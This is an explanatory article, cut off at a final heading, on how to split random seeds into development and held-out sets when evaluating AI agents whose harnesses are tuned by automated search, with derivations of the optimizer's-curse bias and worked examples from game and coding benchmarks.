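# Held-out seed protocols for evaluating AI agents improved by search

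## What does a search over agent designs do, and what does a seed fix?

A held-out seed protocol is a set of rules for measuring an AI agent after an automated search has rewritten the software around it. The agent works through tasks with many steps, such as playing a card game or repairing a program, and chance affects the results. A seed is a number or string that makes an episode of a task repeatable. The search tries many versions of the software on a few seeded episodes and keeps the version with the best score. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so researchers set other episodes aside from the search and publish the score from those.

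Such an agent has two parts: a language model, whose weights stay fixed during the search, and a harness, the program around the model. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the system instructions, the tool descriptions, the management of what enters the model's context, the code that parses and executes the model's replies, and the rule for ending an episode. To answer a question from evidence, an agent needs both a harness that retrieves the evidence and a model that can combine it. Results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, give an idea of how much the harness matters. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists pass rates from 58.0% to 81.8% for leaderboard entries that all run Claude Opus 4.6.

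### The search loop

Lee and colleagues write the goal of the search as

H* = arg max_H E[ r(τ, x) ]

where H is a harness, x is a task instance, τ is the rollout (one complete episode) that the fixed model produces on x under H, and r is the score. The expectation runs over every instance the agent might meet and every way the model might act on it. Nobody can compute that, so a search substitutes an average over a small set of instances. Kim and colleagues, for example, run each candidate harness once on each of 256 questions or puzzles.

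Several recent papers use a search method called Meta-Harness. A run starts from one or more existing harnesses. The search software evaluates each one and stores its source code, scores and execution traces (the prompts, model replies, tool calls and state changes). A proposer, which in the original experiments was the coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.6, then uses ordinary file commands to search this archive for reasons why earlier versions failed, and writes new candidates. A quick test removes candidates that do not run. The software evaluates the rest on the same instances as before and adds the results to the archive, and the proposer starts again. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. Although the proposer can read a lot, it can change only the harness. *HarnessOpt-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of how well models do this job, enforces this limit by giving the proposer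 write access only to the target agent's harness.

Finally, the procedure chooses which design or designs to return. Meta-Harness returns the harnesses that no other candidate beats on all objectives, for instance on both accuracy and the amount of context used. Kim and colleagues take the highest score in the archive. *HERO* (2026), which runs Meta-Harness as a comparison method, keeps the initial harness if no candidate does better.

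The log of the TerminalBench-2 search illustrates how the proposer works. The starting harness passed 64.4% of tasks. The first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a rewritten prompt and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer compared them, attributed the drop to their shared prompt change, and tried the bug fixes alone, which scored 63.3%. The next three candidates also scored below the starting harness. The seventh left the control code unchanged, added a snapshot of the machine (files, installed languages, package managers) to the first prompt, and had the highest score of the run.

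That kind of diagnosis depends on the traces. On a text-classification task, the median candidate reached 50.0% accuracy when the proposer could read everything and 34.6% when it could read only code and scores. To work well, a search therefore needs some episodes that the proposer can study in detail, and performance has to be measured on different episodes.

Automated search over code and prompts is older than Meta-Harness. FunSearch evolved single functions inside a fixed program, and AlphaEvolve evolved whole files of code. Automated Design of Agentic Systems searched over agent designs, and AFlow searched over agent workflows. GEPA evolved prompts, using written reflections on earlier rollouts.

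### What a seed fixes

Computers produce dice rolls and card orders with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream. In *DemoEvolve*, Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for harnesses for the bluffing game Liar's Dice and for two long card games, one of them the poker-based Balatro. In Balatro, the seeds are strings, from AAAAAAA to EEEEEEE, and chance affects the card draws, the stock of the shops, the contents of card packs and the special rules of the boss rounds.

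Che and colleagues put the situation in one line. With seed ρ, the full state of the game moves according to

s(t+1) = F_ρ( s(t), a(t) )

where a(t) is the agent's action. Under a fixed seed F can be entirely deterministic. But the agent does not see the full state, so the next card is still a surprise to it. And the action is an argument of F, which means that the seed fixes how the game responds to each course of play without fixing which course the agent takes.

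For example, in a small dice game, an agent rolls a die as often as it likes each turn and banks the total, but a one ends the turn with nothing. Suppose the seed produces the stream 4, 6, 2, 5, 1, 3, 6, 2. An agent that plans two rolls per turn banks 10, then 7, then rolls the one and gets nothing, for 17 points after three turns. If the same agent rolls a third time on the first turn only, it banks 12, gets nothing on the second turn because it rolls the one, and banks 9 on the third, for 21 points. The stream is the same, but the extra roll moved every later number to a different place in the game. A programmer could keep the later dice in place by giving each turn its own stream, though the agent would still reach them with a different total.

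Language-model agents vary in this way even when the task is unchanged. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of twelve configurations on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it should always pick its most probable next token, did not remove the variation. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the batching of requests can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

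They also traced how such a difference grows. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same Django issue, both at temperature zero, produced the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run planned to "search" for a class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run then looked inside a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second looked through the whole directory and solved the task. In a game, this divergence adds to the game's own randomness, which coding tasks lack. A different purchase in the first shop leads to a different deck for the rest of the run.

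### Three sources of randomness

Papers use the words "seed" and "run" for at least three different things, and a sentence like "we averaged over five seeds" can mean any of them. (To make matters worse, some authors also call the starting program of a search its seed.)

The environment seed, described above, decides which game the agent faces. Playing more games averages over its effect.

The model's sampling determines what the agent does in a given game. Some providers accept a seed for sampling too, but it is less reliable. MASEval's *Seeding for Reproducibility*, a guide to software for running agent benchmarks, lists Google's and Hugging Face's interfaces as supporting a sampling seed, OpenAI's as accepting one on a best-effort basis, and Anthropic's as not supporting one. Running the model locally does not guarantee reproducibility either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test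 of agents that bargain on a user's behalf, notes that seeded sampling in the serving software vLLM is not exactly reproducible when it processes requests in batches. Averaging over this randomness requires several rollouts on the same environment seed.

The two sources of randomness are easy to confuse. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) shows one way to separate them. It uses ten run seeds, each passed to the model provider as a sampling seed. Each run contains three evaluation episodes with their own seeds, so that every method faces the same starting situations. Episodes from the same run are not independent, so the analysis first averages the three and then treats the ten averages as its data. Treating all thirty episodes as independent would have understated the uncertainty.

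The third source is the search itself. If the whole search is run again with the same baseline harness and the same seeds, the proposer may write different candidates and the search may end with a different winner. Measuring this variation requires repeated searches, not more games with the first winner, and whether anyone runs them depends mostly on price. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) repeated one AlphaEvolve search 100 times at its smallest setting, on a problem where beating the published bound cost a few dollars in model calls. Che and colleagues estimate that a single Balatro search costs about $160 in game play alone. They ran one search per condition and state that their statistics do not cover the variation between searches.

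That variation can be large. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search over puzzle-solving programs from three independent draws of starting programs. The three searches solved 9.7, 12.2 and 7.8 more tasks out of 120 than the starting programs alone. All three helped, but a reader who saw only the second would expect a gain about 1.5 times as large as a reader who saw only the third.

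### Development, validation and held-out seeds

Suppose the dice game now has ten turns per episode and a researcher has twenty environment seeds. The baseline harness gives the model the rules and the current total. The proposer will try to improve on this harness.

Seeds 1 to 4 are the development seeds. The proposer may read every score and record of play from them. It writes candidate A, which tells the model to stop at 15 points, and candidate B, which computes the odds in code and stops at 20.

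Seeds 5 to 8 form an optional validation set. The researcher runs the candidates on it and uses the scores to help choose between A and B, but does not show the proposer what happened in those games. Without a validation set, the researcher uses the development scores both to inform the proposer and to choose between candidates.

Seeds 9 to 20 are held out, and nobody runs anything on them until the choice of design is final. Suppose B was chosen because it averaged 88 points on the selection seeds, where the baseline harness averaged 55. On seeds 9 to 20, B averages 74 and the baseline 57. These numbers are invented, but not implausible for this game. The reported result is B's held-out average of 74, a gain of 17 points over the baseline, rather than the 33-point gain seen during the search.

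A selection signal is any score or observation that influences which candidate the proposer writes, the search keeps or the researcher submits. The development scores, game records and validation scores are all selection signals. If the researcher looks at seeds 9 to 20, dislikes B's result and submits A instead, the results on those seeds have become a selection signal too, whatever the set is called. This happens in published work. Kim and colleagues' algorithm alternates harness search with training of the model's weights, then returns the model and harness with the best accuracy on the test set. The test score that measures the winner therefore also helps to select it.

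Papers use different names for their example sets. Lee and colleagues use "search set" for what others call the development set, and *HERO* uses "diagnosis examples" to improve candidates and an "update pool" to choose among them.

### When no held-out seeds are needed

Some searches don't need held-out seeds. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that each get a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to search for a good mathematical object. One of their examples is a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. The graph is the result, and the program that found it can be discarded. Anyone can count the edges and check for short cycles, so it doesn't matter whether the program found the graph by luck.

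*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a solution s whose score R(s) exceeds the best score known so far. Average performance does not matter, and the solver does not have to do well again in a later deployment. The paper's search lowered the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876, and the step function it found certifies the new bound. In this setting, the researchers want the maximum score over all attempts and do not use it to estimate anything else, so it cannot be too high.

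An exact check is not enough for this, because the score must also be the goal itself. The puzzles of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues come from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver sees a few worked examples and has to infer the rule behind them. A computer can check exactly whether a program reproduces the examples. The search found a program that did so on 106 of the 120 tasks, but it solved at most 68, because many of those programs had captured something other than the rule. The same problem arises in AlphaEvolve's other mode, where the search scores a program on a range of problem sizes but the program must work for any size n. A proof can settle whether it does. For one construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, other AI systems proved that the program's answer was correct in general and formalized the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Without a proof, the program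 needs testing on sizes that the search did not use.

Lee and colleagues borrow the term "discovery problem" for their TerminalBench-2 experiment, which used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final evaluation. They did this because the benchmark is small and expensive, a split would have weakened the search signal, and other teams also tune their agents on it directly. They also checked the winning harnesses for strings that gave away particular tasks. Their reasons for running the search this way are fair, but unlike a mathematical construction, a harness has no exact score, because the model behaves differently from run to run, and people who adopt one will use it on tasks outside the 89. The winning harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the hand-built harness it grew out of, a margin of about one and a half tasks on the same tasks used to select it.

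## Why does the best score seen during a search overstate the agent?

A candidate's score on a few seeds reflects both how good the candidate is and how lucky it was. A search that keeps the highest score therefore tends to keep a lucky candidate, and the luck does not carry over to other games. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the values of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, choosing the highest favors overestimated options, so the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

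### Deriving the bias

Write the score of candidate k as

s_k = μ_k + e_k

where μ_k is the candidate's true expected score over all the seeds it might meet, and e_k is an error that averages zero over repeated draws of the development seeds. Assume for now that the candidates already exist when the researcher draws the seeds. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as b's score, since otherwise b would have won. Taking averages gives

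E[s_w] ≥ E[s_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w]

The expected best score is at least the best true value among the candidates (the left-hand part), and the winner's true value cannot exceed that best value (the right-hand part). So optimism, the winner's score minus its true value, is on average zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives essentially this proof, which assumes nothing about the shape of the errors or their independence. The bias disappears only if no candidate ever outscores the truly best one. In any single search, the winner's score may still fall below its true value through bad luck.

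The same reasoning explains why fresh seeds help. Suppose the researcher runs the winner on a second set of seeds, independent of the first. The second set had no influence on the choice, so its errors still average zero for whichever candidate won, and the expected new score is the winner's true value. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) works through this argument and notes the drawback that evaluations used on the second set cannot help to choose a better candidate.

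Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates by calculation. An analyst states in advance what values are plausible and pulls each estimate towards them, more strongly when the estimate is noisy. This removes the bias if the prior beliefs are right. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version that calculates how strongly to pull the estimates from a search's own logs. Language models rewrote their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, four rewrites at a time. Each rewrite was compared with the current instruction on a small fixed set of items, which correspond to seeds. With 16 items, the correction reduced the average overstatement of the reported gain from 10.8 percentage points to 0.7, but in individual settings the corrected figure was still off by up to 8.5 points.

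### How the bias depends on candidates and seeds

The largest bias arises when all K candidates are equally good, because then only luck separates them. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single result, so that a score averaged over n seeds has a standard error of σ/√n. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected best score is

μ + κ_K · σ/√n

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. A simpler formula gives an upper limit:

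optimism ≤ σ · √(2 ln K / n)

To derive the limit, take any positive number t. Because the exponential function curves upward, exp(t·E[max e_k]) is at most E[exp(t·max e_k)]. This second expectation is at most the sum of E[exp(t·e_k)] over all candidates, which for normal errors equals K·exp(t²σ²/2n). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max e_k] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2n, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2n ln K)/σ. The limit also holds for correlated errors. It overestimates the expected maximum error when K is small. Hu and Tang note that √(2 ln K) is 1.67 for four candidates, where the exact factor is 1.03.

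The number of seeds affects the limit on the overstatement much more than the number of candidates does. Quadrupling the seeds halves the limit, while going from 20 candidates to 400 raises it by only about 40%. Still, the limit keeps rising as candidates are added. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment where the best score and the reported score came from the same data. The reported score became more optimistic as the search covered more prompts or programs.

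Hu and Tang measured how the number of selection items affects the bias in four settings, with eight runs per setting and size. When a run used 16 selection items, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Sixteen times as many items should cut the bias to a quarter, and the measured gap fell by at least that much in all four settings. These were not agent tasks, and the scoring rules were deterministic. Hu and Tang expect random variation between an agent's rollouts to make the bias larger.

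K has to include every version that anyone compared, even those tried by hand before the search. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem among users of machine learning, who often try several ways of preparing their data without realizing that this is tuning. If their evaluation doesn't account for this tuning, their performance figures are likely to be too high.

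### Twenty agents that win half their games

Suppose a search produces 20 candidates, each with a true win rate of 50%, and their results are independent. The researcher plays each candidate on five seeds, scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and keeps the one with the highest score.

One candidate wins all five games with probability 1/32. The chance that none of the 20 does so is (31/32)^20, or 0.53, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one has a perfect record. The chance that every candidate wins three games or fewer is (26/32)^20, or about 0.016. So the best score is 1.0 with probability 0.47, 0.8 with probability 0.51, and 0.6 in nearly all the remaining cases. The average is 0.89. Since every candidate has a true win rate of 0.5, the optimism is 0.39. (About 60% of such searches also end in a tie for first place.)

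With 100 seeds instead of five, the expected best score falls to 0.59. The table gives the expected best score for other combinations, all for candidates with a true win rate of 0.5. Sixty candidates is about the size of a typical Meta-Harness run.

| Candidates | 5 seeds | 20 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

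For 20 candidates on 100 seeds, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.62, close to the true 0.59. On five seeds the limit is 1.05, above a perfect score, so the formula is of little use with so few seeds.

The researcher then plays the winner on 30 fresh seeds. Its expected average score is 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.25/30), or 0.09, so a typical result lies between 0.41 and 0.59. A researcher who believed the 0.89 would see most of the apparent skill disappear, although the agent has not changed.

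### What repeated rollouts and shared seeds change

The error in a score has several parts, and they respond to different remedies. The result of candidate k on seed j in one rollout is

y = μ_k + d_j + g_kj + ε

Here d_j is how easy the seed is for all candidates, and g_kj is how well this candidate's way of playing happens to suit this seed. In the dice game, a harness that always rolls twice does well on a seed where the ones would have come up on third rolls. The last term, ε, is rollout noise, the variation that remains when the same candidate plays the same seed again. If each candidate plays n seeds with R rollouts on each, the variance of the error in its score is

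(σ_d² + σ_g²)/n + σ_ε²/(nR)

More rollouts per seed shrink only the last term. The other two shrink only with more seeds.

For example, suppose a candidate wins 80% of the time on half of all seeds and 20% of the time on the rest. Its win rate is still 0.5 and the variance of a single result is still 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from the seeds and 0.16 from the rollouts. On five random seeds, the standard error is 0.22 with one rollout per seed and 0.16 with four. Even with unlimited rollouts it is 0.13, because the researcher would know the candidate's exact win rate on those five seeds but not on the others.

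The 20-candidate example assumed independent errors. Searches usually run all candidates on the same development seeds, which makes the errors positively correlated, because an easy seed raises every candidate's score. The shared part of the error, d_j, cannot change which candidate wins and averages zero over draws of the seeds, so it adds nothing to the expected optimism. If the 80% and 20% seeds are the same for every candidate, only the rollout variance of 0.16 contributes to the optimism, which shrinks by about a fifth.

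Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst will pick an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the winner's estimate is unbiased.

Even when all candidates share the same seeds, rollout noise and the match between a candidate and particular seeds still bias the best score upward, because both vary from one candidate to the next. The development seeds in any one search may also all be easy, which inflates the winner's score further. Comparing the winner with the baseline harness on the same seeds would largely cancel this additional inflation.

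### Optimism, missed candidates and harm

People often use "overfitting" to mean three different things. Optimism is how much the winner's score exceeds its true value. Selection loss is how much worse the winner truly is than the best candidate the search produced. Harm occurs when the winner is truly worse than the baseline harness.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) formally define these quantities for searches over the settings of learning algorithms. They call optimism "meta-overfitting" and selection loss "test regret". Their own term, "overtuning", refers to what the search lost by continuing, measured by comparing the final choice only with candidates that led the search at some earlier point. In about a tenth of the searches they reanalysed, overtuning was severe, meaning that the final choice was worse than the starting configuration.

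In the example with 20 equal candidates, optimism is 0.39 and selection loss is zero, since no choice was better than any other. The search can still do harm if the baseline is better than the candidates. If the baseline harness has a true win rate of 60% and plays the same number of seeds, at least one of the 20 weaker candidates will outscore it about 78% of the time. A search that keeps the highest scorer then replaces the baseline with something worse, and in those cases the reported gain is usually large. One of Hu and Tang's experiments, in which they restarted their loop from an already competent instruction, came close to this. In the first four runs on each of two tasks with 16 selection items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

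As derived above, the expected best score is at least μ_b, so optimism is on average at least as large as selection loss. Smith and Winkler give an example with three options whose true values lie one standard error apart. The option with the highest estimate is truly the best 73% of the time, and its estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 standard errors on average. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 instead, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction, attributed to a mistake in their simulation model. Subtracting the best true value on offer, rather than the true value of the chosen option, gives 0.22. The difference between the two figures, 0.32 standard errors, is the average selection loss.

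Fresh seeds remove optimism from the reported score. If the researcher also runs the baseline on them, they show whether the search made the agent worse, but by then the search has used up its budget. The researcher can detect selection loss only by running the rejected candidates on fresh seeds too, and picking the best candidate from those results would make its score optimistic again.

### When the proposer reads the records

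The derivation assumed that each candidate's error averages zero, which holds only for candidates written without knowledge of the development seeds. A proposer like Meta-Harness's has read the records of play on those seeds. Suppose the records of the dice game show that a one came up on the third roll of most development games, and the proposer responds by adding an instruction to stop after two rolls on the first turn. This raises the development score, but on other seeds the rule has no such advantage and may lose points. The candidate's error was already positive when the proposer wrote it, so its score would be biased even if the search had produced no other candidate.

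Adding more development seeds also helps less here. At the extreme, a harness could store good moves for every development seed and do well on all of them, whether there were five or five hundred. The upper limit derived above no longer applies, because K counts only the candidates that the search ran, while a proposer with access to the records has in effect chosen among all the programs it could have written. The argument for fresh seeds still holds, since it requires only that the final candidate was not fitted to them.

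Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn call the two effects selection-based and adaptive overfitting in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary of that study's results on 64 datasets, larger validation sets reduced selection-based overfitting, but adaptive overfitting could persist. Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, overfitted more than random search but performed slightly better on the outer test data. Adapting to earlier scores also helps a search find real improvements.

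For agents, the clearest evidence comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents. Over 25 optimization runs, the selected candidate gained 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on held-out ones. In 14 of the runs, the researchers found candidates specialized to the task categories the optimizer could see. This specialization was the main cause of failure in four runs, which accounted for 56 of the 125 held-out instances where a candidate scored below its starting version. Luck also contributed, since the development sets held only 10 to 50 cases and most winners led by at most one case.

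A proposer that sees little of the selection items may add little to the bias. In Hu and Tang's early runs, the proposer saw four failures at a time from the selection items. In the later runs, the failures came from a separate pool. After ten or more rounds with 16 items, the bias accumulated since the start was 16.5 points in the early runs and 13.6 in the later ones, with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.7. The difference is within the noise, and the early and later runs also differed in other ways. A harness proposer can also read far more than four short examples.

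Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed how such fitting develops during a search. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each from a known distribution, so they could compute true error. On each dataset they tuned a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which is its error on each portion of the data when trained on the rest. On average, cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but true error fell for only 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted chance features of the sample.

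They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard benchmarks. The simple version has one scale setting for all input features, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each feature. With ideal tuning, the flexible version can never do worse, because it can give every feature the same setting. In practice, the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version won on only one. On the "heart" data, the flexible version scored better on the measure used for tuning but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, against 16.7% for the simple version. A proposer that can rewrite any line of a harness has far more freedom than either classifier.

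Cawley and Talbot concluded that a selection score needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased. When they selected on 256 examples instead of 64, the chosen settings clustered more closely around the true optimum. They also found that evaluations which reuse the selection data favour the methods most prone to overfitting. So if two search methods both report their development scores, comparing them does not cancel out the inflation. The method that fits its seeds more closely can look better even if it produces the worse agent.

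## How should seeds be divided between development and final evaluation?

Researchers in algorithm configuration met this problem before language-model agents existed. They use a program called a configurator to search for the parameter settings that make another program perform best. Many of the tuned programs make random choices, and their users often fix the random seed. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) showed the problems that arise when a configurator tests settings on too few seeds.

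In one experiment, researchers tuned Saps, a solver that looks for an assignment of values that makes a logical formula true. They used a single formula, so tuning and testing differed only in the seeds. The configurator, SMAC, scored each setting by its average number of search steps over 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds. The researchers then measured the chosen settings on 1,000 other seeds, and repeated the procedure ten times. With one seed, SMAC quickly found settings that needed very few steps on that seed, but the improvement did not carry over to the test seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, it progressed more slowly but found settings that did better on the test seeds. SMAC's standard mode, which runs the best settings on more seeds than the rest, was fast and generalized best.

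Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, took longer to adopt the habit. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, noted that papers rarely report which seeds were used for tuning and which for evaluation. They tuned learning algorithms on two small control tasks with three search methods, scoring each setting on 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds. They then tested the best settings on separate seeds (the paper gives both five and ten as the number). The table shows the average cost (lower is better) on one of the tasks, Acrobot, for random search and an evolutionary method called DEHB.

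| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, test | Random search, tuning | Random search, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

In the first three rows, the cost of DEHB's settings was more than four times as high on the test seeds as on the tuning seeds. DEHB also did better than the other method on the tuning seeds in those rows but worse on the test seeds, so choosing by tuning score alone would have picked the wrong method. On the other task, Pendulum, the third method, PB2, had a cost of 77.8 on one tuning seed and 840.7 on the test seeds.

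More tuning seeds did not reliably help. DEHB's test cost on Acrobot rose as the number of tuning seeds went from one to five, though results varied a lot between repetitions (the average of 341.3 has a standard deviation of 183.1). Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring each setting on many seeds makes the search harder. In their experiment, a new seed means training a new agent from scratch, which can fail outright, whereas in a harness search a new seed changes only the game and the model stays the same. The gap between development and held-out seeds is therefore probably smaller for harnesses, but the same remedy applies. Eimer and colleagues recommend publishing the tuning seeds, the test seeds and the selection procedure, and testing every method, including the baselines, on the same test seeds.

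### The splits in DemoEvolve

Che and colleagues used a generous split for Liar's Dice and a very tight one for their two long card games, Balatro and Slay the Spire 2.

The researchers ran six searches on Liar's Dice, a game in which players bid on dice they can only partly see, one for each combination of two game versions and three model pairings. Candidates usually played five development seeds, though some later ones played ten. In each search, the researchers selected a candidate using only development reward, then ran it and the baseline harness on 30 held-out seeds, numbered 120000 to 120029 for one version and 130000 to 130029 for the other. They played every seed twice with the players' seats swapped, so that going first could not favor either side. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Average held-out reward was 0.392 for the baseline and 0.800 for the selected candidates, which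 scored higher than the baseline in all six comparisons.

Each card game had five seeds, three for development and two held out. During the search, each candidate played each development seed once. The chosen harness then played three new games on each of the five seeds. The table gives the average round reached in Balatro (with a cap) and the average floor reached in Slay the Spire 2. All three searches used Meta-Harness. In one, the proposer could also search the web, and in another, DemoEvolve, it could read nine recordings of skilled human play.

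| Harness | Balatro, development | Balatro, held-out | Spire 2, development | Spire 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.00 | 16.83 | 20.00 | 18.17 |
| Meta-Harness | 19.33 | 16.33 | 23.67 | 23.17 |
| Meta-Harness with web search | 16.67 | 17.00 | 27.44 | 24.83 |
| DemoEvolve | 23.33 | 20.00 | 30.33 | 28.83 |

The results in the development columns come from new games on the three development seeds, rather than from the scores used to pick the winner. They therefore don't reflect lucky results in the original rollouts, but they may still reflect overfitting to those seeds. DemoEvolve's human recordings also came from the same three seeds.

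The search did not fit the baseline harness to any seeds, yet in Slay the Spire 2 the baseline scored 1.8 floors lower on the held-out seeds than on the development seeds. This suggests that the two held-out seeds are harder (or that the baseline was unlucky on them). DemoEvolve also scored 1.5 floors lower on the held-out seeds, but its gain over the baseline was 10.3 floors on the development seeds and 10.7 on the held-out ones, so there is no sign of overfitting in this game. In Balatro, its gain fell by about half, from 6.3 rounds on the development seeds to 3.2 on the held-out seeds. Plain Meta-Harness beat the Balatro baseline by 2.3 rounds on the development seeds but scored 0.5 rounds below it on the held-out seeds, and its winning edit never ran.

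Each held-out average comes from six games, so the loss of 0.5 rounds is three rounds in total, which one unlucky game could produce. The Slay the Spire 2 result is much larger. DemoEvolve's harness got through the first act in all six held-out games, while the baseline did so in one.

### The same development seeds throughout, or new ones each round?

Che and colleagues kept the development seeds fixed because, if each candidate played different games, a change in score might come from an easier game rather than from the edit.

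The saving can be calculated from the error terms introduced earlier: σ_d² for how much seeds differ in difficulty, σ_g² for how well a candidate happens to suit a seed, and σ_ε² for rollout noise. With n seeds and one rollout on each, the difference between two candidates' scores has the variance

2(σ_g² + σ_ε²)/n

when they share the seeds, and

2(σ_d² + σ_g² + σ_ε²)/n

when they do not. Take again the game in which every candidate wins 80% of the time on half the seeds and 20% on the rest. On five shared seeds the standard error of the difference is 0.25, and on five separate seeds it is 0.32. The search would need about eight separate seeds per candidate to compare them as precisely as with five shared ones.

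The drawback is that the proposer keeps reading records of the same few games. A typical Balatro search has about 60 development rollouts, so the proposer may see each of the three seeds played about 20 times. The shops on those seeds can offer opportunities that other seeds lack, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that repeated optimization can exploit those opportunities.

A compromise is to change the seeds between rounds but give all candidates within a round the same ones. The current best harness must then be rerun each round, because its old score came from different seeds. With two new candidates per round, ten rounds and three seeds per round, this raises the number of Balatro rollouts from 60 to 90, and the cost from about $128 to about $192 at the $2.13 per rollout that Che and colleagues report. The proposer also can no longer compare scores directly across its whole archive.

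SMAC's standard mode is another compromise, since it keeps adding seeds for the settings that look best. It performed best in the Saps experiment, but it can replace its current best setting after testing on only part of the training set. If that part is unrepresentative, the new setting may be worse. Eggensperger and colleagues show a case, which they call rare, where tuning made a solver worse even on the training instances.

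Adding or changing seeds takes little compute in short games like Liar's Dice, so there is not much reason to show a proposer the same five games for a whole search. The fixed set is easier to justify for Balatro, as long as the development scores are used only to guide the search.

### Random or hand-picked assignment

For most games, random seeds and consecutive seeds work equally well, provided the researcher divides them into two sets without looking at the results. Dividing them by outcome causes problems. Eggensperger and colleagues reconstructed an earlier benchmark for the solver Lingeling, in which the benchmark's designers had put the hard formulas in the test set and the rest in the training set. Tuning improved Lingeling on the training formulas but not on the test formulas, and the tuned settings' scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of only 0.15. In another experiment,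 with a different solver and a uniform family of puzzles, the correlation was 0.99. The Lingeling formulas also came from mixed sources, so the split was not the only problem.

Researchers have reasons to choose development seeds deliberately, since a game that every candidate loses in the first round gives the proposer little information. Eggensperger and colleagues advise choosing training instances so that the initial settings can solve roughly 75% or more of them, if possible, but warn that removing hard cases biases the search towards easy ones. A researcher might instead pick seeds where the baseline harness failed, to give the proposer more failures to diagnose. The baseline's score on those seeds would be low partly through bad luck, so almost any candidate would appear to improve on it. Neither practice harms the final measurement as long as nobody picks the held-out seeds that way.

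Purely random assignment can produce unequal sets when there are few seeds, as may have happened in Slay the Spire 2. Stratifying the seeds by difficulty helps if their difficulty is at least partly known in advance. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models improve harnesses, sorted tasks into difficulty levels and then divided each level at random, which gave 160 validation tasks for the search and 448 for the final evaluation.

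Evo-Bench ran 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks to measure difficulty. It also dropped tasks on which better harnesses did not tend to score higher, and favored tasks where this relation was strongest. Eggensperger and colleagues advise against running anything on the test set in advance. Evo-Bench did so before its searches began and kept the results out of them, so the comparison between the two sets remains sound. But the filter does change what the final score means, because gains on tasks chosen for their sensitivity to the harness will probably be larger than gains on ordinary tasks. The 12 harnesses also came from earlier searches by four models, three of which later took the top three places on the leaderboard. Those three may be the best models, but the tasks may also suit the kind of harness they write.

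### Two sets or three

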